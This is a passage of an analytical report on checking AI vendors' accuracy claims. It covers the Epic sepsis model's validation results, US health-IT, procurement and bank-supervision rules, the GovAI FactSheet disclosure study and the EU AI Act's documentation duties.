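| Patients without sepsis | 930 | 800 |
| False alerts (17% of them) | 158 | 136 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 23 / 181 ≈ 13% | 66 / 202 ≈ 33% |

The model has the same sensitivity and specificity in both hospitals, but an alert is about two and a half times as likely to be right in the second. A vendor that tested its model on very sick patients could truthfully advertise that a third of its alerts were correct, while a general hospital that bought it would find that only one in eight was. In practice, sensitivity and specificity would probably change too, because sepsis is harder to identify when everyone on the ward is ill.

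### How both AUCs can be correct

The share of patients with sepsis explains the false alerts but not, by itself, the gap between Epic's AUC and Michigan's. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. The two teams had defined sepsis and its onset differently.

Epic counted the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis. Singh objected that billing varies between hospitals and departments, and his team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Cull and colleagues tested the same model in 2023 with a definition that used diagnosis codes and got an AUC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the definition by scoring a newer version of the model on the same 198,494 encounters under three standard definitions.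 The three AUCs were 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85, and the number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832.

Timing probably mattered even more. Epic had defined the start of sepsis as the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics, and the model also used antibiotics as one of its inputs. A score that rises after the doctor has ordered treatment counts as a success in the statistics but gives the doctor no new information. The Michigan team therefore left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened. In a 2024 study, Kamran and colleagues found an AUC of 0.62 for the whole hospital stay and 0.47 for predictions made before treatment began, slightly below the 0.5 expected from chance.

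The mix of patients also changes the result. When Lyons and colleagues tested the first version at nine hospitals in one network, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, and the two hospitals with the most sepsis had the lowest AUCs. Dutta and colleagues included everyone who visited the emergency department, and 68% of the encounters ended with the patient being sent home from there. Such patients are easy to rank below someone with sepsis. Under one definition, the AUC was 0.89 for all encounters but 0.75 for patients admitted to the hospital from the emergency department.

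Researchers also have to decide what counts as one prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that many studies judge the model once per patient, although it produces a new score every few minutes. The model is much worse at predicting whether a patient will develop sepsis soon, which is what a nurse who gets an alert wants to know.

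### Epic's reply

Epic told Jercich that the Michigan team had used a hypothetical set-up without the tuning a hospital should do first. It said the team's low threshold suited a rapid response team that wanted to flag more patients, and that a higher one would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

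A hospital can reduce false alerts by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more sepsis cases, and this model was already missing two-thirds of them. The choice of threshold also does not affect the AUC, so it cannot explain the drop to 0.63.

The 183 patients, about 7% of all the sepsis cases, are a better argument because earlier treatment might have saved some of their lives. To find them, staff would have had to respond to alerts in roughly 6,900 hospitalisations, or about 38 for each patient they would otherwise have missed. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a response involves. A nurse could take a quick look at 38 patients, but giving 38 people antibiotics to help one would be hard to justify.

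### The revised model and later tests

Epic released a second version in 2022. Each hospital can train it on its own past patients, and Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters. The new version also uses a clinical definition of sepsis, known as Sepsis-3, instead of billing codes. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, and this time outside researchers found similar or better results. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. On the same patients, the old version's AUCs were 0.65 to 0.84.

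The comparison of both versions on the same patients is more reliable. Comparing the new version's 0.82–0.92 with the 0.63 from 2021 would exaggerate the improvement, because the old version also scored above 0.63 in the newer study.

One possible flaw is that staff were already receiving the new model's alerts. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, a patient counts as having sepsis only if someone orders a culture and gives antibiotics, and an alert can prompt both. The alerts could therefore cause some patients to be counted as having sepsis, and those cases would then be counted as correct predictions. Sepsis rates did not rise after the hospitals switched models, which is some reassurance. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by having the model score every patient without showing clinicians the scores, and they still got 0.89.

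The alerts remain a burden. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each health system so that the model caught 60% of cases. At those thresholds, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, and staff would have to deal with 24 to 69 alerts to catch one case that would begin within four hours. The thresholds ranged from a score of 14 to 37, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could get far too many alerts or far too few.

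The 60% figure also excludes some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, and at Michigan 30% of sepsis cases began during that period. If those count as misses, the model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of all cases. Staff may spot many of the excluded patients without help, because they arrive already very ill, but a hospital that expected warnings for 60% of its cases would get fewer.

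Better prediction doesn't necessarily save lives, and Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure deaths. Dutta and colleagues cite one before-and-after study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after staff began receiving alerts from the first version of the model. But the hospital may have started recording milder cases at the same time, which would lower the death rate by itself.

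In August 2025, Epic said that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the second version of the model and that more than 100 still used the first. A buyer who reads the encouraging 2026 results needs to check which version it runs and whether anyone has trained the model on local patients. All four health systems in the study had trained it locally, so the results don't show how it performs without that training.

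### Do vendors' figures usually shrink?

Patel and colleagues gathered 22 outside studies of Epic's predictive models, covering more than 2.3 million patients. They could combine the results for five of the models.

| What the model predicts | Epic's AUC | Combined AUC in outside studies | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |
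| Death in the coming months | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |

Epic's figures were higher in every row, but the gap ranged from trivial to very large, so a buyer can't correct a vendor's claim by subtracting a fixed amount. Even where the average result was close to Epic's figure, individual results varied widely. The deterioration model's AUC ranged from 0.63 in one group of COVID-19 patients to 0.85 at one hospital. Some of the other rows are based on only two or three studies, and researchers may be more or less likely to publish when a well-known product fails.

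Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run such a model silently before using it. This takes staff time, and a small hospital might need a year to collect enough sepsis cases for a stable answer. It is still the most direct way to find out how many alerts staff will get and how many will be right.

### The rule that made vendors explain their models

A hospital could have foreseen part of the problem if it had known that Epic defined sepsis using billing records and timed its onset from when a doctor acted. For nearly two years, the US rule HTI-1 has required vendors to supply this kind of information. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency, sets the criteria for certified health-record software, which hospitals must use to take part in a Medicare incentive programme.

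Since January 2025, the HTI-1 rule has required certified software that supplies a predictive tool to give users 31 "source attributes", according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These include who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, its known risks, its training data, how the developer validated it and how well it performed. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that the list covers uses outside the tool's scope, and that users must be able to reach a plain-language description from within the software. Developers also had to manage the risks of their tools. But the rule set no minimum accuracy, and a hospital that read all 31 items would still not know how the model performed on its own patients.

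In December 2025 ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would drop these requirements and remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The agency received more than 6,400 comments, and the American Hospital Association asked it to keep the requirements for decision-support tools, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The final rule, which ONC published on 28 October 2026, removes only 14 criteria. But it still ends both the source attributes and the risk-management duties when it takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. As of early December, they are still formally in force.

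ONC relied partly on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information. Those reports are plausible, since a nurse responding to an alert has no time to read about training data, but they are weak evidence that the information was useless. The people most likely to need it are those who choose the tool and set its threshold, and a hospital may have only a few of them.

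Vendors can still supply the information under the final rule. Many of the capabilities ONC no longer requires will now depend on contracts, as Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) points out. A hospital can copy the old list into its next contract. A large hospital group will probably get what it asks for, but a small rural hospital has much less bargaining power and is also the buyer least able to run its own test.

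### Companies that could not support their figures

Epic could at least show which data and which definition its AUC was based on. US authorities have acted against three other companies, alleging that they had much less to support their accuracy claims. All three cases settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that uses generative AI to summarise patients' conditions for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with the company, alleging that its figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. Pieces denied this and paid no penalty.

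To claim a rate that low with 95% confidence, a company would need qualified people to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe error (0.99999^300,000 ≈ 0.05). It would also have to define "severe". Under the settlement, if Pieces advertises such a figure, it must define the measure and explain how it calculated it, or have an independent auditor assess the product. Pieces must also warn customers about known harmful uses.

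Evolv Technologies sells AI-based security scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals. In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Evolv had falsely claimed its scanners would detect all weapons while ignoring harmless items. According to the FTC, scanners in schools had missed weapons, including a seven-inch knife that someone later used to stab a student, and had stopped pupils over laptops and water bottles. Schools faced the same trade-off as hospitals setting a sepsis threshold, because a more sensitive setting finds more weapons but also stops more pupils carrying harmless items. Evolv's settlement with the FTC bars it from misrepresenting how well its scanners detect weapons or how often they raise false alarms. It also required the company to let certain school customers cancel their contracts.

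The third company, Workado, sold a tool meant to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that independent testing had found it only 53% accurate on general-purpose text, hardly better than guessing if half the texts came from an AI. The underlying model was built to classify academic writing, but Workado marketed it for a much wider range of material. Under the settlement, the company may not make accuracy claims without competent and reliable evidence, and it must keep that evidence, notify customers and report to the FTC on its compliance.

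The chatbot vendor's two-page datasheet could mislead the hospital in the same way without a single false number. (Some vendors answer public-sector questionnaires without giving any performance results.) Suppose the datasheet says "96% accurate", and that 80% of the vendor's test questions were about appointments and bills, which the chatbot answers correctly 99% of the time. The other 20% were about preparing for a procedure, and it gets 84% of those right. The overall figure is

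0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.84 = 0.96

If half the hospital's patients ask about procedures, accuracy falls to 91.5% and the share of wrong answers rises from 4% to 8.5%. Nearly all the errors would be about fasting, medicines and other preparations, where a wrong answer can do the most harm. The hospital could work this out in advance if the datasheet gave results for each kind of question, along with the number of questions and who marked the answers.

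## Vendor self-reports in government purchasing: the GovAI FactSheet

When a datasheet leaves out what a buyer needs, the buyer can send the vendor its own questions. A small city rarely has the staff to write good ones or the bargaining power to insist on answers. Many state and local governments in the United States have therefore joined the GovAI Coalition, which had more than 850 member agencies by August 2025. Its main tool for questioning vendors is the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions about an AI product.

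### The form and the registry

The coalition began in San José, California, where companies had hesitated to explain how their products handled privacy and data, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. About 50 agencies met in November 2023, and in March 2024 the group published the FactSheet and standard contract clauses for AI systems. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) considered these two templates critical to reforming how governments buy AI, but its article was co-written by someone who worked for San José.

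The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* is a form that a vendor fills in with free-text answers during the purchasing process. It covers the product's purpose, intended field, training data, bias, poor operating conditions and any independent evaluations. The vendor should describe every option and the default settings for any configurable feature. It should also name its performance metrics, give its current results and explain how a customer can monitor them after installation. A county hospital that got full answers from the chatbot company would learn more about the chatbot than it could from the developer's system card.

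Some agencies include the FactSheet in a formal call for bids, while others send it when they are still deciding what to buy. The GovAI Coalition keeps completed forms in a searchable registry. An earlier version of its form, the *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, included a warning that the coalition might publish vendors' answers. Vendors must submit a form to join the coalition. Coalition staff mainly check that the form is complete, so each agency has to judge whether the answers are accurate or useful.

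### What 39 vendors disclosed

In *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues studied 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025. Working separately, two of the researchers scored the answers on each form from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive disclosure), using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. They settled disagreements by discussion. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten public officials.

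| Subject | Scored 1 | Scored 2 | Scored 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use and its limits | Not stated | Not stated | 16 |
| Training data | 22 | 10 | 7 |
| Performance | 21 or 22 | 17 or 18 | 0 |

Some of these figures come from subtraction. The paper gives the number of forms with the lowest score for evaluation as 22 in one place and 21 in another, a difference too small to matter. Answers about governance, such as who in the company is responsible for the AI, were also sparse. Some vendors left the responsible-AI strategy box empty or supplied a broken link.

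Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, but even there fewer than half got the top score. One company that sells software for recognising objects in city streets wrote that its training datasets were "collected with proprietary methods". It added that the collection was legal and exceeded industry standards, but did not identify any of the data. The maker of a chatbot for residents scored 2 for saying that it trained the chatbot on web pages its government customers had already published. That is more informative, but an official could still wonder whether the chatbot learned from those pages or only looks things up in them, and what data the underlying language model was trained on.

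The performance answers are the most troubling for a buyer. In 21 of the 39 forms, the vendor reported no results, and in 18 of those it named a metric or a concept such as accuracy but gave no number. One vendor wrote that its productivity chatbot "demonstrates high accuracy based on internal validation tests", which scored 1. Surveys of public model cards found a similar weakness, but those developers had chosen what to write about, while these vendors were asked directly about their current results.

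Even the forms with numbers were hard to use. Another productivity chatbot's vendor reported precision of 79.5% against a target of 90%, and scored 2 because it did not explain its method. The company deserves credit for reporting that it had missed its own target. But the same figure could come from 31 correct answers out of 39 or from 1,590 out of 2,000. Chance could move the first result by about 13 percentage points either way and the second by about 2, so the smaller test would not be enough to be sure that the product had missed the target.

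None of the vendors reported results on a public dataset, which Kuehnert and colleagues see as a weakness because outsiders cannot compare the products. The lack of public results matters less to a city choosing software to review building permits. A private test on 500 real permit applications would probably be more useful to the city than a public benchmark, provided the vendor described the applications and how it scored the results. The vendors in the study usually described their test data only as "internal" or "proprietary".

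Several vendors answered the question about performance with business results. One reported that its product cut the time to write a report by 70 to 90 percent. That figure matters to a short-staffed department, but the department also needs to know how many mistakes the resulting reports contain.

### Why the answers are thin

Many vendors treated the FactSheet as an advertisement. The registry is public and searchable, so a form may be the first thing a potential customer reads about a product, and one vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Some officials were happy with this. For example, a finance specialist in a small city told the researchers they cared about how the product solved the problem, not how it worked. That priority is sensible, but officials need test results to know whether a product solves the problem.

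Vendors also worried about who else would read their answers. Anyone can request government documents under public records laws, and one vendor expected its answers to reach competitors. Another would not describe its methods because "that's our edge". Legal risk affected small firms most, since they often have no lawyers to advise them on what they can safely put in writing.

A competitor, though, could learn almost nothing about how to copy a product from its error rate. Vendors more likely withhold the number because an honest one can look bad. A hurried official comparing "79.5%" with "high accuracy" might prefer the second product even if it is wrong more often. As long as buyers don't penalise vendors for omitting the number, a vendor can lose business by reporting it. An agency could change this by announcing that it will treat a missing number as a poor one, which would give vendors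 with decent results a reason to publish them.

Many of the vendors build on another company's model, and they told the researchers they could not describe its training data or licences because they had never seen them. Some suggested a standard list of common models to choose from, since "everyone is using GPT". Such a list would be an improvement if it included each model's version and host.

Many of the poor answers about training data arise because vendors rely on another company's model, but this doesn't explain the missing performance results. The company selling the hospital chatbot can't find out what text the model's developer collected, but it can ask its own chatbot 500 questions and count the wrong answers. A vendor that reports no such results has either skipped a basic test or decided not to share what it found, and a buyer should want to know which.

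Longer answers would not help every agency. Vendors and officials acknowledged that governments may lack staff who can interpret technical detail, so a city might be unable to tell a careful evaluation from a careless one. Agencies often rely on SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates as a rough guide to whether a company has basic procedures. This is reasonable, since a small city could hardly examine a vendor's security itself, but a familiar certificate may also make an official less worried about a vague answer on accuracy. Kuehnert and colleagues found no comparable certificates for a model's behaviour, biases or fitness for a particular job. AIUC-1 now covers some of this for AI agents.

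### A form for starting conversations

Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the FactSheet works better as the start of a conversation than as an assessment. Officials can still use a vague answer to decide what to ask next. For example, if a vendor says it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process", as one did, an official can ask who the reviewers are, what share of outputs they see and how often they overrule the system. A privacy specialist in one city recalled a vendor that had answered as well as it could because it trusted the city not to use the answers against it.

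They advise the coalition not to base any quality certification on FactSheet answers alone. They suggest that agencies combine the form with audits, trial runs or their own tests, and share with one another how past purchases turned out.

The study strongly supports the first part of this view, that the form does not work as an assessment. The vendors had all joined a voluntary effort to disclose more, so companies that stayed away would probably disclose less. Scoring involved some judgement, and the paper reports high initial agreement between the scorers without giving a figure. A more generous scorer might have given a few forms a 2 instead of a 1. But checking whether a form contains a performance result takes little judgement, and 21 forms had none. The scores do not show whether the vendors' answers are true.

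The evidence that the form starts useful conversations is much weaker. The researchers did not follow purchases from the first FactSheet through the follow-up questions to the final decision, so they cannot show that agencies eventually got the missing information. They relied on participants' own accounts, and many participants were active in the coalition, where the researchers also volunteered. All nine vendor interviewees worked for organisations with 200 people or fewer, so a large AI developer might have quite different reasons for disclosing little.

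Talking with the vendor also removes only some of the obstacles. An official can explain an unclear question, and a vendor has less reason to write advertising copy for a customer it already knows. But follow-up emails may be public records too, and the vendor still can't describe training data it has never seen. An agency without technical staff may not know what to ask next. To find out whether the FactSheet is worth using, the coalition could record what agencies learned from follow-up questions and compare those purchases with ones that began with an ordinary sales call.

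### What federal agencies must ask for

The US federal government is the world's largest buyer of goods and services, so it can demand more than a city can. Its current rules for language models began with *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025. Under the order, agencies may buy only language models that are ideologically neutral and "truth-seeking", which includes admitting uncertainty.

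Memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), is the White House budget office's guidance on applying the order. It directs agencies to request at least four things from anyone selling them a language model.

| Required item | What a vendor could send | What it shows about truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | The developer's list of permitted and forbidden uses | Nothing directly |
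| Model, system or data card | A card the developer has already published | Test scores, if the card has any |
| Resources for users | A tutorial or developer guide | Perhaps some advice on avoiding errors |
| A way to give feedback | An email address | Nothing until users complain |

The minimum is less demanding than the FactSheet because most large developers already publish everything on the list. A company reselling someone else's model could probably comply by sending a few links. An agency could receive all four items without seeing any test of whether the model is truthful or neutral, the two properties the order is about.

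Agencies may ask for more if the planned use calls for it. The optional items include system prompts, the results and methods of bias tests, scores for honesty and accuracy, and any filters or fine-tuning that a reseller has added. Knowing the reseller's additions would help a buyer in the hospital's position, since they are part of how the finished product differs from the developer's model. But Vought advises against demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, and accepts that what a reseller can supply depends on the developer's cooperation.

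Nobody outside the vendor has to verify this information. M-26-04 requires the agency to get enough information from the vendor to decide whether the model complies, but does not require it to run a test or hire someone who can. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) points out that the memorandum does not ban any particular model and mainly requires vendors to supply information.

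Federal vendors face consequences that vendors who fill out the FactSheet may not. Vought tells agencies to make the disclosure requirements material to eligibility and payment, so that an agency can end the contract if the vendor refuses to fix a violation. A contractor that knowingly lies about something material to payment may also face a claim under the False Claims Act. These penalties discourage lying, but they pose little risk to a vendor that honestly submits a vague model card.

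Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. In May the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter on how its own purchasing should follow the memorandum. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. National security systems are exempt. So are models that an agency obtains under a free open-source licence, though Vought still expects agencies to check these models before using them.

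### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many of the contracts that other federal agencies buy through, went further by issuing an AI contract clause. It published drafts in March and June 2026 and the final version on 28 September, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). Since 19 October, new GSA solicitations have had to include the clause if a language model is a material feature of the purchase and will receive or produce government data.

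The June draft would have required contractors to ensure that their models were truthful and neutral. The final clause requires only "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy and objectivity. This is more realistic, because no current language model is always right, but a vendor could meet the standard by documenting careful work on a model that still gets many facts wrong.

FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government also "reserves the right to conduct automated assessments" of the model for truthfulness, bias, safety and other factors. The government can suspend use of the model at any time. A federal buyer can therefore test the model itself instead of relying on the vendor's claims, but it isn't required to.

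The government may test for "unsolicited ideological content", among other things, but critics doubt that anyone can define it. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what the phrase meant. Without an agreed definition, two agencies could test the same model and reach opposite conclusions. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, welcomed the removal of most references to "unbiased AI principles", which she considers technically and contractually unworkable. Contractors must still hand over documentation and testing methods related to those principles if the government asks.

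The clause deals more directly with changes to a product, requiring contractors to report within seven calendar days any material change that makes the model's outputs materially more biased, less truthful or less safe, or worsens its performance. Contractors need earlier test results to notice a decline, so this duty gives vendors a practical reason to run the tests that 21 of the FactSheet vendors did not report. But many contractors rent their models from developers and may hear of a change late or not at all. According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), they remain responsible even when they don't control the model. That should make them press developers harder for information.

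Contractors must also vet the subcontractors that handle government data. They can show they have done so with the subcontractors' own attestations and existing audit or certification documents, so a SOC 2 report may serve as evidence here too. Such a report suits the clause, which is mainly about protecting government data.

A product that works through several steps, such as searching for documents and then acting on them, must give the government a summary of the steps it records, including an audit trail. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* notes that the requirement does not include explaining the model's internal reasoning. An agency could still use the trail to check what the product did in a sample of real cases without relying on the vendor's summary of its own performance.

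A city could copy the testing right into its own contracts at little cost. It might seldom have the money to run tests, but a vendor that knows a customer may check its accuracy figure has more reason to supply one that a test would confirm.

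## What bank supervisors and the EU AI Act let a buyer rely on

A city can mostly decide for itself how thoroughly to check an AI vendor, but supervisors may ask a bank how it checked. In the United States, these supervisors publish guidance on how a careful bank examines its vendors. The European Union's AI Act puts more of the work on vendors by requiring them to write certain documents and give them to certain people.

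Suppose a bank with customers in the United States and Ireland buys a chatbot much like the hospital's, from a small software company that rents its model from a large developer. At first the chatbot answers questions about accounts and fees. Later the bank also wants it to interview loan applicants and score how likely each is to repay. The bank remains responsible for how it uses the chatbot under both bank supervision and the EU AI Act, but the two regimes differ in which documents the bank can demand and how much work those documents save.

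### The US guidance on vendors

The main US text is the *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*. The Federal Reserve issued it in 2023 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. Its basic principle is that a bank has the same duty to operate safely and legally whether it does a job itself or pays a vendor to do it.

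SOC reports appear in one item on a long list of things to check. A bank "may consider" reviewing such reports and certificates when they are relevant and available, and may also consider whether their scope and results bear on the vendor's work. The chatbot's SOC 2 report is therefore relevant to the privacy of customers' messages but not to whether the chatbot quotes the right overdraft fee. Under another item, a bank can check whether marketing accurately describes the vendor's capabilities. That check would cover an unexplained "96% accurate" on a datasheet.

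Under the 2023 guidance, a bank whose vendor won't answer its questions should record what it could not find out and work out what risk that leaves. It can then look for the information elsewhere, add controls or monitoring, or choose another vendor.

Regulators announced a proposed replacement for this 2023 guidance on 11 September 2026, in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026). According to National Law Review's *Banking Agencies Propose to Replace the 2023 Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), they believe the 2023 version turned into a checklist and discouraged banks from using newer vendors. Under the proposal, banks could use audits and certificates when they monitor a vendor. But if a vendor refuses to provide information that the bank reasonably needs, substitutes may not be enough to keep the risk within what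 the bank is willing to accept. A bank could show that passage to a reluctant vendor.

The proposal gives less help with assessing the model's developer. It would let a bank look at how its vendor manages subcontractors instead of overseeing them directly. For the chatbot, the bank would judge the developer mainly through the software company's checks, and it would learn very little if the software company had only read the system card.

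Lawyers disagree about how demanding the proposal is. Mondaq's *Banking Agencies Propose More Prescriptive Third-Party Risk Management Framework* argues that it is stricter than it looks, because it lists specific elements for policies that a bank's board must approve. But the draft states that banks will not face supervisory action for failing to follow it. Regulators are taking comments until 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), and the 2023 guidance stays in effect until they adopt a final version.

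### Vendor models and the gap around generative AI

In the 2011 version of a second set of guidance, SR 11-7, which covers models, regulators expected a bank to validate its own use of a vendor's model and to obtain the vendor's test results and the model's known limitations. If the vendor kept its code secret, the bank was to rely more on benchmarking and on changing the inputs to see how the output changed. The bank also needed a plan in case the model became unavailable.

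On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), so a vendor that still advertises compliance with SR 11-7 is citing withdrawn guidance. Under SR 26-2, the same principles apply to vendor products even though a bank may be unable to get the vendor's code, data or methods. Someone inside or outside the bank should validate the product. The bank should understand the model's design, development data and performance, and keep comparing its outputs with actual outcomes.

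For this bank, the most important part of SR 26-2 is a footnote that excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The bank has to determine the controls for such tools through its general risk management. If the chatbot only collects an applicant's answers and passes them to a conventional statistical model, the guidance covers that model. If the language model produces the score itself, the guidance doesn't apply, although the score is probably harder to validate.

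The OCC said in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new text, that the agencies would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) lists no such request up to 13 November.

SR 26-2 is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it is not enforceable. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

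The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November, when it announced a framework for its examiners in *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). (The title is the federal government's new name for AI.) The framework ties the strength of controls to the consequences of a failure rather than to technical sophistication. For example, the OCC (2026) notes that a simple agent allowed to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By that reasoning, the bank's loan scorer needs much closer attention than its fee chatbot, even if both use the same model.

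National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) lists reliance on someone else's model among the factors examiners may weigh under the framework. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that validating a system once may not be enough if model updates, prompts or a vendor's modifications can change its behaviour. A system card describes a model around the time of its release, so the same changes can make it out of date.

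The OCC's framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) describes the framework's language as largely permissive, with frequent use of "may" and "could". A bank would still be unwise to ignore it. US regulators were already asking banks how they limit AI agents, track their decisions and shut them down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). A bank can't fully answer those questions from the software company's documents, because the answers depend on what the bank has connected to the chatbot and who is watching it.

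### What a bank can do when the vendor won't explain

The bank can still do a lot under the US guidance even if the software company refuses to show it the system prompt and the model's developer refuses to describe the training data in any detail.

It can test outcomes. For the fee questions, it can run the same kind of repeat test as the hospital, using its own price list. For the loan scorer, the bank can run the product silently on old applications and compare the scores with what happened. If it has 2,000 past loans and 5% of the borrowers defaulted, there are 100 defaults to find. Suppose the scorer flags 60 of them. The standard error is

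√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049

so the true detection rate is probably between 50% and 70%. The bank would also have to count the good borrowers the scorer flagged, as a hospital counts false sepsis alerts. And the test covers only people to whom the bank actually lent money. It doesn't show whether the scorer would have been right about the applicants the bank turned away.

A bank can monitor a product after buying it. PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* points out that a vendor may add AI features or switch to another model under an existing contract. The article reports that the law firm Polsinelli advises negotiating notice of material changes, audit rights and limits on using customers' data for training. Without a notice clause, the bank has to repeat its test questions on a schedule to detect changes, and it may detect them late.

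A bank can limit how it uses an AI product. Under SR 26-2, a bank that urgently needs a model before validation is complete should consider restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. SR 26-2 doesn't cover language models, but the same approach works for them. The bank could let the chatbot explain fees and send every loan question to a person. To try the scorer, it could start with small loans, have a loan officer make each decision without seeing the score, and then compare the two. These limits don't require the vendor's cooperation, so they are often the most practical option.

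The bank can prepare a replacement. The 2023 guidance includes planning to move the work to another vendor or back inside the bank. The bank should therefore keep its own copies of the test questions, marked answers and conversation logs, and occasionally try a rival product on the same questions. It should also check which model the rival uses, because if both chatbots run on the same one, switching won't fix a problem with the model itself.

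The bank cannot learn from any of this whether the developer had the right to use its training data. It needs either the developer's cooperation to find out or a contract that makes someone else pay for any losses if the developer lacked that right.

### Who owes which document under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, the "provider" is the company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name, and the "deployer" is the organisation that uses it. Here the software company is the chatbot's provider and the bank is its deployer. The large developer is the provider of a general-purpose model, one that other companies can build into many products.

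| Document | Who supplies it | Who is entitled to it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | Provider of a high-risk system | National authorities, and an outside assessor if the law requires one |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer |
| Written agreement on information and access (Article 25) | Provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers | The parties to it |
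| Model information (Article 53, Annex XII) | Developer of a general-purpose model | Companies that build the model into their own systems |

Technical documentation is the most detailed of these. It covers the system's design, its training data, the risks the provider has identified and how it tested the system, and it includes test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Where relevant, Annex IV also requires "datasheets" on the training data, similar to those Gebru and colleagues proposed. But the documentation goes to the authorities, and Article 11 gives the bank no right to see it.

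The instructions for use that the bank receives must state the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, and the foreseeable conditions that could reduce that accuracy. They must also explain how to interpret the output and how staff should oversee the system and, where appropriate, give performance for particular groups of people. Properly completed instructions will supply most of what was missing from the FactSheets that Kuehnert and colleagues studied, but the accuracy figure will still come from the vendor's own test.

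To write these documents, the software company needs facts from the developer. Article 25 requires the two to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the software company needs to comply. The Act also protects trade secrets, so they could still argue about how much is necessary.

Article 53 covers the model whether or not the finished product is high-risk. Annex XII sets the minimum information the developer must provide, including the model's intended tasks, the acceptable use policy, the maximum size of inputs, and the type and origin of the training data. It does not list test results. But the developer's information must still let another company understand the model's capabilities and limitations, which seems hard to do without test results.

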